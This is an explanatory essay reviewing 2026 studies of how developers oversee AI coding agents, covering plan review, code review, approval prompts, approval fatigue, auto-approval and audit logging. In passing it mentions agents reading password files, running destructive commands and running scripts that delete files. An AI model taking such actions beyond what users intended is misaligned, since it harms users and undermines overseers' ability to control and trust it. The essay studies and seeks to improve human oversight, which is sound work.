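Developers oversee a coding agent mostly before and after it runs. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the same large technology company. The developers set limits for the agent in advance, worked out a plan with it and checked the code afterwards, but rarely watched it while it ran. Many broke their projects into small tasks so that mistakes would be easy to find. They regarded the plan as the best place to prevent mistakes, which helps explain why users reject so many plans and so few commands.

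The developers also took shortcuts. Some treated a good plan as proof that the agent had followed it, or passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Others skimmed the changes, or trusted the agent because they didn't know the programming language well enough to judge. Dhanorkar and her co-authors regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, which is fair when the result is code that somebody can fix later. The shortcuts are much riskier for actions that leave no trace in the code, such as reading a file of passwords, which an agent can do even if it follows its plan and its code passes every test.

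Developers who carefully check the code an agent writes seem no more careful than others about approving its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the others, 67% did, a difference that chance could easily explain. The actions included running destructive commands and reading sensitive files.

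Wu and colleagues' survey also found that developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and were no more likely to use safeguards. Developers who deliberately delegate more to an agent would be expected to compensate with other safeguards, such as restricting its access. Some of them surely had good reasons, but as a group they seem to have reduced their review without making up for it elsewhere.

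Of the developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had heard of none. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for how long and how often people had used agents. Some other difference between the groups probably explains it, since hearing about accidents is unlikely to make people careless. Still, an employer shouldn't expect a talk about past accidents to make developers review actions more closely.

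Developers' own accounts suggest a mixture of good judgement and habit. Of the 107 people who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain wider access to the computer. That is sensible, because those requests can do the most damage. But 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. One interviewee "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. Almost half said they read requests carefully, which is hard to reconcile with the test in which 86% of people approved a clearly dangerous command, even allowing for the different participants.

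Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approval as a preference. Some tools learn from a user's past decisions which requests to stop showing. If the user made those decisions while tired or in a hurry, the tool will permanently stop showing some requests because of a lapse of attention.

Sometimes even a careful reader of an approval prompt can't make a good decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that the user's review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt didn't contain enough information to judge the action. A request to run an installation script, for example, looks routine, but the prompt shows only the script's name. If the script also deletes files, the user can't learn that from the prompt, so the fault lies with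 the company that designed the prompt.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that developers using an agent have to do their own work while supervising the agent's, and that the companies selling agents tell users to check everything without giving them a workable way to do it. They want the people who build agents to add pauses at important moments, and employers to rotate staff and train them to recognise fatigue.

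The surveys suggest some easier improvements. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who looked at a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code were less likely to approve dangerous commands without close review, perhaps because they were more careful to begin with. Salerno and colleagues suggest that a prompt should show whether the user can undo the action, so that people can focus on the actions they can't undo. Among their respondents, 57.9% asked for a lasting log of what the agent had done. Only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited their agents' actions, so many of the others would struggle to find out later what they had approved.
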